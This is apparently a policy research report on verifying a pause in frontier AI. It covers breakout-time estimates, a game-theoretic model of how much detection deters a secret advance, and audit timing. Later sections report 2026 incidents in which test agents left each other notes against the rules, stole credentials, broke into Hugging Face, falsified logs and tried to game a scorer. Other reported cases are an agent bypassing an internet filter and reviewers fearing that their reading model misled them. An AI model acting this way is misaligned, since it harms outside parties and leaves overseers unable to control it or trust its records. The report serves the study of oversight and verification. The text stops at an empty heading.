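Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop is already strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They multiply three quantities:

- how much software efficiency grows for each per cent of growth in research effort (about 1)
- how much research effort grows when models become more capable
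- how much capability grows with software efficiency (about 6.5, on a scale built from Epoch's index of AI capabilities).

The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1, so each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt it is real. If it is real and all of it came between the two models' releases, it works out to a factor of 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9%, per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of more than ninefold.

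The calculation is sensitive to its inputs. The first quantity is the growth of software efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, both assumed to be threefold a year. But the paper also lists an estimate of tenfold a year for efficiency, which would lower the threshold to about 7% per point, so 9% would be enough. Research effort may also be growing faster than assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note on the paper, two of its authors call the calibration "very loose" and say that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026). Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to keep rising. The joint paper also concludes that the threshold hasn't been reached yet, so the two sides differ mainly about the next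 few years.

The time that some steps take sets a firmer limit. Chan and colleagues point out that frontier training runs can last three months or more. If a decisive system needs one new run of that length, the breakout time can't be much under 13 weeks. A violator could avoid a new run by improving an existing model after its main training, or shorten the run by using a more efficient method. A tenfold gain in training efficiency would cut a 13-week run to about nine days, but the violator would have to find that gain first.

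*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models how the length of a development cycle limits acceleration. It uses a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, to measure how much an improvement speeds up later research relative to how quickly further progress gets harder. When this number is above 1, improvements build on each other from cycle to cycle. But even with unlimited research effort, a small gain can't multiply by more than this number per cycle. With a reproduction number of 2 and a three-month cycle, the gain can double at most four times a year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) similarly finds that growth can't approach infinity at a finite date unless the time each cycle takes quickly approaches zero.

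In Burtsev's model, a system can cross the threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate, so the parties might not notice that their audit schedule was out of date.

Compute may be the tightest limit, but the evidence is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A million automated researchers would have to share the same chips, and some would duplicate each other's work. The limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but this limit largely disappears if small experiments predict large runs well enough. The laboratories have data that could settle the question but haven't published it.

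### What a hidden project would need

A violation could become decisive fastest if the violator had a whole frontier data centre. A violator that has to hide from inspectors has fewer chips, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) collects evidence on how much that would slow it down.

Barnett (2025), whom Scher cites, examined the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them had required less than the equivalent of eight H100s, a common AI chip. That is around 10²¹ operations in total, which eight H100s running at 40% of their rated speed complete in about four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of this size. Automated AI researchers might not need a large site either. If a frontier developer's chips can run millions of them, a thousandth of those chips can run thousands, about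 as many as a frontier company has on its staff today.

However, small experiments are often misleading. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), cited by both Scher and Cunningham and colleagues, found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on scale. They estimate that efficiency in the main training phase improves 1.5x a year for small models and 2.5x a year at frontier scale. At a tenfold multiplier, a tenfold gain in efficiency would then take 30 weeks at small scale and 13 weeks at frontier scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which better algorithms add nothing once training compute becomes the limiting factor.

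Both findings can be true. Together they suggest that a careful violator could look for ideas on a few hidden chips for as long as it liked, then move to a large data centre to test the best ones at scale and train the final model. Inspectors would probably notice only the second stage, so the breakout time that matters for them would start there, with much of the work already done. A country that had secretly stockpiled enriched uranium would have a similar head start in building a bomb.

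A violation could progress slowly while it is hidden. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut worldwide effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. If progress is proportional to effort, a project with a tenth of the earlier effort would have to be ten times as productive to match the ordinary pace. AI agents are a harder problem, because the threat of prison does not deter them and anyone who has a capable model can copy it.

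### Estimates of the breakout time

Nobody has measured a breakout time for AI. Every figure under three months in the table below assumes either a speed multiplier that no laboratory has reported or that a single change could be decisive. But negotiators couldn't safely rely on the longer figures, because most of them are for systems that still need people. Even a year would be shorter than the two to three years proposed as a standard for AI agreements. Unless the table says otherwise, each figure is the time needed to make what would ordinarily be one year of progress.

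| Breakout time | Assumptions | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hours, minutes or seconds | One specific change is enough | Opinion (Brundage, who also considers months or more possible) |
| 4–5 weeks | Multiplier of 13 or 10 from the first day; chips are no constraint | Model (Chan and colleagues for the 10x pace) |
| 11 weeks | Multiplier of 10, no new chips | Model, with growth rates from Genewein and colleagues |
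| 13 weeks or more | The decisive system needs one new training run of today's length | Measurement of the run length only (cited by Chan and colleagues) |
| 17 weeks | Effective compute grows three times as fast; in August 2025 experts gave this a 20% chance by 2029, and skilled forecasters 8% | Opinion (survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues) |
| 26 weeks | A sustained multiplier of 2, which Anthropic had not found by September 2026 | Model (simple division) |
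| 12 months for a distance of 1.5 years; 18 months for 3.8 years | The violator starts at today's pace with full automation; r stays constant; no other bottleneck | Model (fitted to the 18 months of Chan and colleagues) |
| One year | No speed-up, as in Epoch's benchmarking up to August 2026 | Measurement of the pace only (cited by IFP) |
| Two years | No speed-up and no new chips | Measurement of growth rates only (Genewein and colleagues) |

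## A model of a monitored pause: how much detection deters a secret advance

A country considering breaking an agreement has to weigh what it might gain against the chance that the other side finds out in time. That chance can deter it even when it is well below 100%. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how high the chance has to be when two rival powers have paused frontier AI development and monitor each other. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, offers the result as a test for Plan A, a proposed five-year pause, and for any similar agreement. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, but the central result takes only a few lines to derive and is easy to check by hand.

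### Two countries and four outcomes

The model has two countries, a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Both have agreed to stop making their AI models more capable, though they continue safety research. Either could secretly start advancing again.

Gan assigns each country a payoff, a number for how good an outcome is for it. Survival is worth 1. Strategic control over the technology is worth another 4, which the countries share equally unless one breaks away and takes it all. A catastrophe destroys both values. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

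| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| It advances and the other never answers | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoners' dilemma, in which each does better by advancing whatever the other does. If the other pauses, a country gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If the other advances, it gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. So both advance and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both paused.

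Monitoring gives the other side a chance to restart its own programme. A country that learns of a secret advance in time can wait for a payoff of 0.6 or restart for a payoff of 1.0, so its threat to restart is credible. If it restarts, the violator also gets 1.0 instead of the 3.2 it hoped for. Gan adds no sanctions, so only the risk of losing its head start deters the violator.

### How likely detection has to be

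In the model, confirmed findings arrive at random, at an average rate of m per month. The chance that none arrives in a short time dt is 1 − m·dt, and multiplying these chances over a response window of w months gives e^(−mw). The chance of a finding in time is therefore

P = 1 − e^(−mw).

A violator gets 1.0 with probability P and 3.2 otherwise, which averages 3.2 − 2.2P. Complying yields 2.5. Cheating stops being worthwhile when 3.2 − 2.2P is no more than 2.5, so P has to be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

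To turn this into a rate of findings, Gan defines the temptation to break out,

ξ = ln[(breakout − race) / (cooperation − race)] = ln(2.2 / 1.5) = 0.383,

and the condition becomes m ≥ ξ/w. With a window of 12 months, deterrence needs 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. That looks far too slow, since the average finding would come 19 months after the window had closed. It is enough because about a third of the findings come early, and the violator can't know whether it will be one of the unlucky ones.

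If a country tries a breakout anyway, it succeeds 68% of the time. This level of monitoring therefore protects against a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but protects poorly against one that misjudges the odds or wants victory more. Cutting the chance of success to 10% takes ln(10)/w findings a month, six times as many as this level provides.

The countries will also pay only so much for monitoring. In the example, it costs each of them 27 times the number of findings per month. Each gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 from the pause, so neither will pay for more than 1.5/27 = 0.056 findings a month. Monitoring can both deter and be worth its cost only if ξ/w is below this ceiling, which requires a window of at least 6.9 months. With a shorter window, the countries could still build a system that deters, but they would rather race than pay for it.

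### Why the window shrinks during the pause

The follower catches up by doing its own research and by picking up knowledge from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower approaches a leader that has stopped. Closing the last of the gap depends on the follower's own research, which is slow, so it takes 12 months to make up a six-month lead.

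If the follower's own research has a constant speed a, and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap G each month, then

catch-up time = (1/δ) · ln(1 + δG/a).

During the pause, the gap stays the same because neither side improves its models, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which is close to the growth that Google DeepMind's estimates for hardware and spending imply. Gan also assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research. A country that starts cheating a year into the pause can therefore do its own research twice as fast as on the first day, or four times as fast if it starts after two years.

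When fitted to a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, the simple formula gives a catch-up time of 8.2 months after one year of pause and 5.1 months after two. The full model, in which research also speeds up as the follower's models improve, gives similar results. The table assumes that the leader can restart immediately, so the response window equals the catch-up time.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Findings a month needed to deter | Payoff of the pause after monitoring costs |
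|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, the window reaches 6.9 months and monitoring uses up the whole gain from cooperating. By month 24, each country would be left with 0.70, less than the 1.0 it gets from racing. An outsider comparing the two countries' best models would see no change during this time.

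The date when cooperation ends depends heavily on the model's inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. Cooperation ends at month 10.9 either if the leader needs two months to restart or if compute doubles every three months instead of six. A freeze on new chips would presumably remove the time limit, since growing compute causes it. Gan suggests that the follower match the leader's safety research, which would make the pause safer and so more valuable. This lowers the required chance of detection from 32% to 27% and extends cooperation to month 25.5.

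### How much depends on the chosen numbers

Gan says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, and that the other national values are also illustrative. If a government values control at 8 instead of 4, the payoffs rise to 4.3 for the pause, 6.4 for a breakout and 2.2 for a race, and the chance of detection needed to deter a breakout rises from 32% to 50%. If control matters so much that nothing else counts, the chance needed approaches 70%. With these catastrophe risks, even a very ambitious government can be deterred without near-certain detection.

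If the risk of catastrophe is higher, the leader's threat to restart may not be credible. In the scenario on which Gan bases the model, a race at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, twice the figure in the payoff table. Restarting would recover control worth 2, but with only a 20% chance of survival the expected gain is 0.4. That is less than the 0.6 of extra development cost, so the leader would rather wait, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually lowers the risk, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, and the countries can cooperate only from then until month 10.4.

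A much safer race causes the opposite problem. If a race has a 28% chance of catastrophe, the leader would certainly restart, but avoiding a race is worth so little that cooperation lasts only the first few days at the example's monitoring cost.

The model also assumes that every finding of a violation is correct. Suppose instead that a country that complies faces a 10% chance that a false accusation ends the pause and starts a race. Complying is then worth 2.35 instead of 2.5, and the chance of detection needed rises from 32% to 39%. The countries would also be willing to spend less on monitoring, since it might end the agreement by mistake. The monitoring cost covers only resources. Gan leaves out the risk of espionage by inspectors, which a government that fears it would count as a further drawback.

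The example has a clear leader and a much weaker follower, whose own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed. More evenly matched rivals leave less time to detect a secret advance. A follower that is still six months behind but has the leader's compute catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the example's cost, the two would never reach an agreement. If they are also equal in capability, any secret advance puts the violator ahead at once, and the time left to detect it depends on how large a lead is decisive. Gan finds that cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, but can't start if it takes only six.

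The cheater might also be the leader. Gan assumes the follower would always have 12 months to respond, although this window should shrink too as the leader adds chips. If the window shrinks and a decisive lead is again 12 months, the date is also month 12.4.

### From months to weeks

Gan's response windows are mostly several months long, while some of the breakout times proposed for AI are a few weeks. By the same arithmetic, a 21-day window (0.69 months) requires 0.383/0.69 = 0.55 findings a month for deterrence, ten times the cost ceiling in Gan's example. That ceiling depends on an invented price, so the factor of ten means little by itself. But whatever the price, a three-week window requires about 17 times as many findings a month as a one-year window.

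Gan doesn't model audits either, and a finding from an audit can't arrive on the first day. Suppose auditors come at random, on average once every T days, and need a review time of L days. To produce a finding within w days they have to arrive in the first w − L days, so

chance of timely detection = 1 − e^(−(w − L)/T).

The last column of this table assumes that audits happen every 91 days on average, that review takes two weeks, and that auditors always recognise a violation once they look.

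| Response window | Findings a month needed to deter | Compared with Gan's cost ceiling | Chance that quarterly random audits detect in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 weeks | 0.032 | 0.6x | 98% |
| 26 weeks | 0.064 | 1.1x | 84% |
| 13 weeks | 0.13 | 2.3x | 57% |
| 5 weeks | 0.33 | 6x | 21% |
| 3 weeks | 0.55 | 10x | 7% |

With the original payoffs, which require a 32% chance of detection, these audits deter a secret advance if the window is at least seven weeks. If a government cares only about control and the required chance is 70%, the window must be about 18 weeks. In both cases, the breakout time must exceed the window by the response time.

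If auditors miss half of the violations they look at, the effect is the same as auditing half as often, and the chance of detection in a three-week window drops from 7% to 4%.

For a window w and review time L, the average interval between audits can be at most (w − L)/ξ. With a one-year window and a two-week review, that limit is about two and a half years. With a three-week window and the same review time, it falls to 18 days, because an audit must start in the first seven days to finish within the window. Cutting the review to three days would raise the limit to 47 days. So when the window is this short, cutting 11 days from the review has the same effect as auditing about two and a half times as often.

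If L is longer than w, the chance is zero at any frequency. Two weeks is only a guess at the review time, and the investigations of agent incidents in 2026 are a better guide.

The shrinking window also makes audits less likely to detect a secret advance in time. Against the weak follower in Gan's main example, the chance of timely detection falls from 98% at the start of the pause to 83% after two years, which is still more than enough to deter it. Against a follower with as much compute as the leader, the chance falls from 73% to 22% over the same period, because by then that follower needs only 1.22 months to catch up. Audits that would deter this follower at signing would no longer do so two years later, even though nobody had changed the agreement or trained a better model.

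### Fixed or surprise inspections

The older theory of inspection games helps with the choice between a published schedule and surprise visits. Mathematicians developed it from the early 1960s, first for arms control and then for nuclear safeguards. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, distinguish two aims an inspector can have. In "playing for time" games, the inspector tries to minimize the delay before detection. In "critical time" games, the inspector wins if it detects the violation within a fixed period and loses otherwise. They trace the critical time to the IAEA's conversion times. Gan's model is also a critical time game.

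*Imperfect inspection games over time* belongs to the first group because the inspector's loss grows in proportion to the delay. This assumption suits a leaking pipe or a firm that underpays its taxes, but it fits a race for a decisive lead poorly, because the victim loses very little until the end of the window and then nearly everything.

When only the average delay before detection matters, surprise gives an inspector no advantage over a violator who can wait and see whether a visit has happened. Suppose the inspector has one visit to make between two annual inventories. If the violator has to choose its starting date at the beginning of the year, a well-chosen random visit holds the average delay to 1/e of a year, or 4.4 months. If the violator can wait, the average delay is six months, the same as with an announced visit in the middle of the year. With k visits, the average delay for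 a violator who waits is a year divided by k + 1. *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) analyses a sequential game of this sort. An AI laboratory would know when auditors had visited, so it resembles the violator who can wait.

With a critical time, whether fixed or random visits work better depends on whether the window is longer than the interval between visits plus the review, which is about 105 days for quarterly audits with two weeks of review. If the window is longer, a fixed schedule catches every violation that auditors can recognise, and random visits do slightly worse because they sometimes leave long gaps. If it is shorter, random visits do better, though with a three-week window they catch only 7% of violations in time, compared with 0% for a fixed schedule.

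*Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) uses the same test of success as Gan, that a violator should expect to gain less from cheating than from complying. Avenhaus and Krieger include false alarms in that comparison. They assume the inspected side would rather comply without an alarm than be falsely accused, and would rather be falsely accused than caught cheating. An inspector who lowers the alarm threshold therefore catches more violations but also makes compliance less attractive. In one of their examples, where the gain from cheating is large compared with the penalty, the inspected side cheats whatever threshold the inspector picks.

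### When a late finding still deters

Gan treats detecting a violation after the window closes as worthless. A successful violator keeps its entire gain of 3.2. Most deterrence research, by contrast, studies people whom the law can still punish.

In *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the US National Institute of Justice (NIJ) summarizes a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin and ranks the certainty of getting caught far above the punishment as a deterrent. In a later chapter, *Deterrence*, Nagin reports that making long sentences longer has little or no effect. In one experiment, though, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail strongly motivated people to pay overdue fines. Researchers have studied the speed of punishment much less. Nagin points out that its effect is ambiguous even in theory, because someone facing prison may want to get it over with, whereas everyone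 prefers to pay a fine later. NSI (2024) ranks speed second, behind likelihood and ahead of severity.

*Swiftness and Delay of Punishment* (Dušek and Traxler, 2024) directly tested the effect of prompt punishment, using tickets from Czech speed cameras. It drew on delays of up to three months when the cameras were new, and later on a random assignment of tickets to quick or slow processing. Drivers slowed down sharply after a ticket and stayed slower, with no robust difference between quick and late tickets. Delays of four weeks or more reduced the share of fines paid on time by 7 to 9%. Quick tickets also had a large mechanical benefit, presumably because drivers keep speeding until the ticket arrives.

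This is fairly good evidence that a delay of a few months doesn't ruin deterrence for people who can still be punished. But it concerns small fines and individual drivers, none of whom became immune to fines by continuing to speed.

Gan's payoffs can be extended to cover violators who can be punished. Suppose nobody ever detects a breakout in time, but auditors eventually find it with probability r, and the violator then suffers a punishment of size D. Cheating then yields 3.2 − rD, so complying is better once rD exceeds 0.7, a little under half of what each country gains from the pause. It hardly matters whether the punishment comes after three months or twelve, as long as the violator is still around to suffer it and someone is willing to impose it.

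A company that deceives its own government meets both conditions. The government can fine the company, take away its chips and prosecute its managers, and it has a reason to do so because the company has put the agreement at risk. Delayed audits should therefore work reasonably well against companies and individual engineers. But if the government ordered the company to cheat, it won't punish the managers, and the foreign government has to punish a state. The Iran case shows how long that can take, even when the state is weak.

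The prospect of being caught late can also deter a country if the violation wouldn't be decisive. Suppose a country secretly runs twice the permitted number of agents for two months and gains a few months of progress. When its rivals find out, they can still allow themselves the same progress or refuse to renew the agreement. The violator will then have spent money and lost trust for a brief advantage.

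A government also can't be sure in advance that its breakout will be decisive. If a failed attempt ends in a race, with a payoff of 1.0, then even without monitoring an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 68%, the same figure as before. Doubt about success therefore deters in the same way as the risk of detection. If a failed violator also expects a late punishment worth 1, the chance of success has to be above 78%. Estimates of AI breakout time differ so widely that an honest adviser could hardly promise a government either figure today. But governments sometimes believe overconfident advisers, and real progress in automated research would remove some of the doubt.

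The remaining case is a state that has already won, which Gan assumes happens when the follower overtakes the paused leader. In the paper's own calibration, however, even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the whole 36 months, the leader still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6. That milestone is a system that surpasses top human experts in every field. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to learn from and its own research is slow, while the leader restarts with three years' worth of new chips. Gan acknowledges this and limits the model to cases where a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because its owner can use it before either side reaches the milestone. If winning means reaching the milestone first, the leader could learn of this breakout two years late and still win.

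The result depends on the follower having less compute than the leader. In the model, if both countries have the same compute, whoever is ahead stays ahead once both run at full speed. A follower that starts six months behind overtakes the paused leader after 4.4 months and reaches the final milestone after about 20 months, while the leader is still waiting for its scheduled restart. Even if the leader restarted in month five, it would not reach the milestone first.

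## The 2026 agent incidents: how long real log investigations took

In 2026, several companies had to work out from their logs what their own agents had done. Nobody has yet had to investigate a breach of an AI agreement, but the dates from these investigations can replace some of the guesses about how long a review would take. In the best-documented case, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data.

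### The Hugging Face attack by date

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well agents find and exploit software flaws. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, so some may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass and found they could leave each other notes in a shared store of software packages.

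- 8 July: The first notes appeared. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.
- 10 July: An agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and passed them on.
- 11 July: Before dawn (UTC), an agent tricked a Hugging Face server into returning confidential data. By late afternoon another was running its own commands there, and within 13 hours of that the agents had administrator access to several groups of machines. About 700 agents took part.
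- 13 July: Hugging Face locked out the agents that were still active.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose agents were behind it.
- 19 July: A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about odd activity in the company's own systems.
- 20 July: OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack, which connected the two investigations.
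- 21 July: OpenAI (2026) told the public.
- 26 August: OpenAI published a 37-page report, and outside reviewers published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Hugging Face had noticed the intruders by the third day. The attack fell on a weekend, which may have caused some delay, since the company later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. OpenAI took 12 days from the first note, and nine days from the first theft, to learn that its agents were responsible. Before it knew this, it had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

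By then the attack was over, and detection had done little to end it. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped running early on 12 July, before anyone intervened, and the outside reviewers couldn't establish why.

### Alerts that came early and changed little

The delay looks worse when counted from May. An agent in a training run left a similar note on 12 May, and others answered. On 26 May a team at OpenAI saw agents using the notes and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents that were scanning the internal network. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym run and found the notes, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

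On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the package store. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator rights over it. They took the store offline, rebuilt it and blocked the route the agents had used. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the new notes appeared a day later. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents didn't know about the message board at the time or see why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on.

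The discovery on 20 July came 69 days after the first note in May, and for 55 of those days somebody at OpenAI had already seen part of the problem. The June alert came within a day of the agents' first break-in to the package store, so faster detection would have made almost no difference. OpenAI lacked a rule for what the person on call should do with such an alert, and a way to get the news to someone who could connect it with what the other team had seen in May. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This supports live monitoring, but OpenAI made the claim in hindsight, and its staff would still have had to act on the alert.

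The July response shows roughly how long a shutdown takes under the best conditions, when the owner of the machines has full control and is eager to stop. OpenAI began shutting down the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July. Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July staff reported that they had stopped all work with the family of research models behind most of the attack, but on 29 July they found another version still running. A foreign government demanding such a shutdown would have to allow for at least those ten days, plus the time needed to persuade the other side.

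### How long it took to read the logs

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company used AI agents to work through more than 17,000 events in its own logs in hours, a task that would usually have taken people days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines. Auditors who rely on a commercial model could have the same problem in the middle of an inspection.

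This analysis established which systems the intruders had entered and which credentials they had touched, but it couldn't show who had sent the intruders. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later reconstruction by Hugging Face that covers about 17,600 actions and concludes that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions.

Finding out what the agents had been trying to do and how they had organised themselves took far longer. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions on 29 July, including which models took part, what the agents did and whether they tried to conceal it. They then spent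 six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked mainly from transcripts, each of which recorded one agent's reasoning and commands and was often millions of words long.

| Visit | Material | What the reviewers could say |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then some 200 more; the full set of messages arrived late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts and the full set of messages | How the agents reasoned and communicated, but the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity |
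| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | Who did what and when, with over 90% of the activity covered |

OpenAI picked the first transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third visit, it used a simple text search that caught every agent known to have used the main message board. The reviewers tested this set by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. The agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity, but many transcripts had gaps. Some agents also communicated through other channels, which the reviewers think carried only a small part of the traffic.

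The reviewers spent much of the time getting usable data. The messages came as about 1.2 million entries, because agents had cut most files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so the reviewers had to reconstruct those times. They proposed a more complete dataset on 3 August, were told that it would take substantially longer to assemble, and received something close to it on 15 August. They submitted their final draft on 19 August, and comments, redactions and preparations for publication took another week. The report was published 28 days after the questions were agreed.

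Three people could not read 1,300 such transcripts in six days, so they had AI agents do most of the reading, using OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The reviewers spot-checked it but often had to take it on trust, and some errors went unnoticed for a while. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, which may have made the agents look better than they were. GPT-5.6 Sol had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the reviewers say they can't rule out that it misled them. They believe a competent person with enough time would have made fewer mistakes, but that they could not have done the investigation in the time they had without AI.

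Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to study roughly five days of activity by 1,200 agents. At the same rate, studying a full quarter would cost about $7 million. A government could easily afford that, but finding enough people to check the results would be harder.

At least 96 of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified. The reviewers only learned this on their third visit, more than five weeks after the first falsifications. They found no entry that an agent had managed to change after it was written. The false entries were false from the start, so a chain of fingerprints would not have exposed them. Anyone reviewing logs afterwards therefore has to compare them with a second record that the agents couldn't reach, which lengthens the review. The falsifications found were small tests and easy to spot, but the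 reviewers concede that they could have missed subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two accounts may refer to different logs, but neither explains the discrepancy.

OpenAI also had a lot of control over the review. It set the period in scope, supplied the data and the model used to read it, and could remove anything non-public from the text. The reviewers state that, apart from the redactions they marked, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They didn't examine the events in May, the break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July or OpenAI's handling of the alerts, so the dates of its internal detection come only from the company. An inspector from a rival country would be unlikely to accept these terms, and negotiating different ones could take longer than the review.

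The published accounts still differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI and Hugging Face describe an attempt to obtain the solutions, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's scoring worked so that they could fool it.

### Three other incidents

OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after the event. OpenAI therefore knew 10 to 40 days before the government did, depending on when in August it found out.

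Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The disclosure therefore came at least 13 weeks after the first break-in.

The third case was much quicker. On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and reported the incident by 25 September, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Staff were on guard after the summer, and one agent's conversation with a chatbot is far easier to reconstruct than the work of 1,200 agents.

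In the table, a dash means that the accounts cited above give no date or mention no outside investigation.

| Case | Event | Internal detection | Disclosure | Independent reconstruction | Days from event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, seen from Hugging Face | 11–13 July | by 13 July | 16 July | 26 August | 5 |
| The same attack, seen from OpenAI | first note 8 July | alert 19 July, own agents identified 20 July | 21 July | 26 August | 13 |
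| Agents' notes during OpenAI's training runs | from 12 May | 26 May, by one team | 5 August, at a security conference | — | 85 |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September, to the government | — | 84 |
| Anthropic's three breaches | from April | — | 30 July | — | 91–120 |
| Agent that reached an outside chatbot | 20 September | — | by 25 September | — | 5 or fewer |

Half of these cases took about three months or longer to become public, which is roughly what a quarterly audit would achieve. The delay to disclosure overstates the detection delay, because companies can wait before they announce what they know. A duty to report would shorten that wait. But the table includes only incidents that somebody noticed, and any that are still undiscovered have longer delays than these.

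### Would a treaty inspector be faster or slower?

In July, no auditor was ready with agreed rights and tested tools. A standing body could decide in advance which records a laboratory must keep, require a time on every action, and receive complete copies as the work happens. It could also test its log-reading software on old cases. Once Wijk and colleagues had nearly complete data, they finished a draft four days after starting their third visit, although they had learned a lot on the first two visits. A well-prepared team could probably finish a case of this size in one or two weeks if the inspected side doesn't contest the result.

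But these were accidents, and the companies wanted to know what had happened. OpenAI's staff answered questions and produced more data when the reviewers asked. The agents had written out their plans in plain language and, as far as the reviewers could tell, were trying to fool an automated scorer and rarely thought about hiding from people. A government that had ordered a violation could withhold the records of its agents' reasoning, dispute every inference and tell the agents to keep quiet. Review would then take longer than the 28 days seen here, perhaps much longer. By the formula in the previous section, even a review of four weeks instead of two cuts the chance that random quarterly audits catch a violation within a five-week response window from 21% to 7%.

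Break-ins are also easier to notice than forbidden research. Hugging Face was a victim with its own logs and a strong reason to raise the alarm, and OpenAI used Hugging Face's list of stolen credentials to make the connection within a day. Secret AI research inside a country's own data centres would have no such victim, and it wouldn't need to scan networks or steal passwords, the kind of behaviour that set off OpenAI's alerts.

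How long a review takes also depends on what the agreement requires auditors to prove. In May, two weeks after the first note, a team at OpenAI saw from the messages alone that agents had communicated when they weren't supposed to. The reviewers needed most of August to work out what the agents were using that communication for. Auditors could therefore reach a finding within days if an agreement bans all unapproved communication between agents. If the agreement instead forbids agents to do AI research, auditors have to establish the purpose of the work and should expect a review closer in length to the one in August.

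## Proposals that rely on records and inspectors

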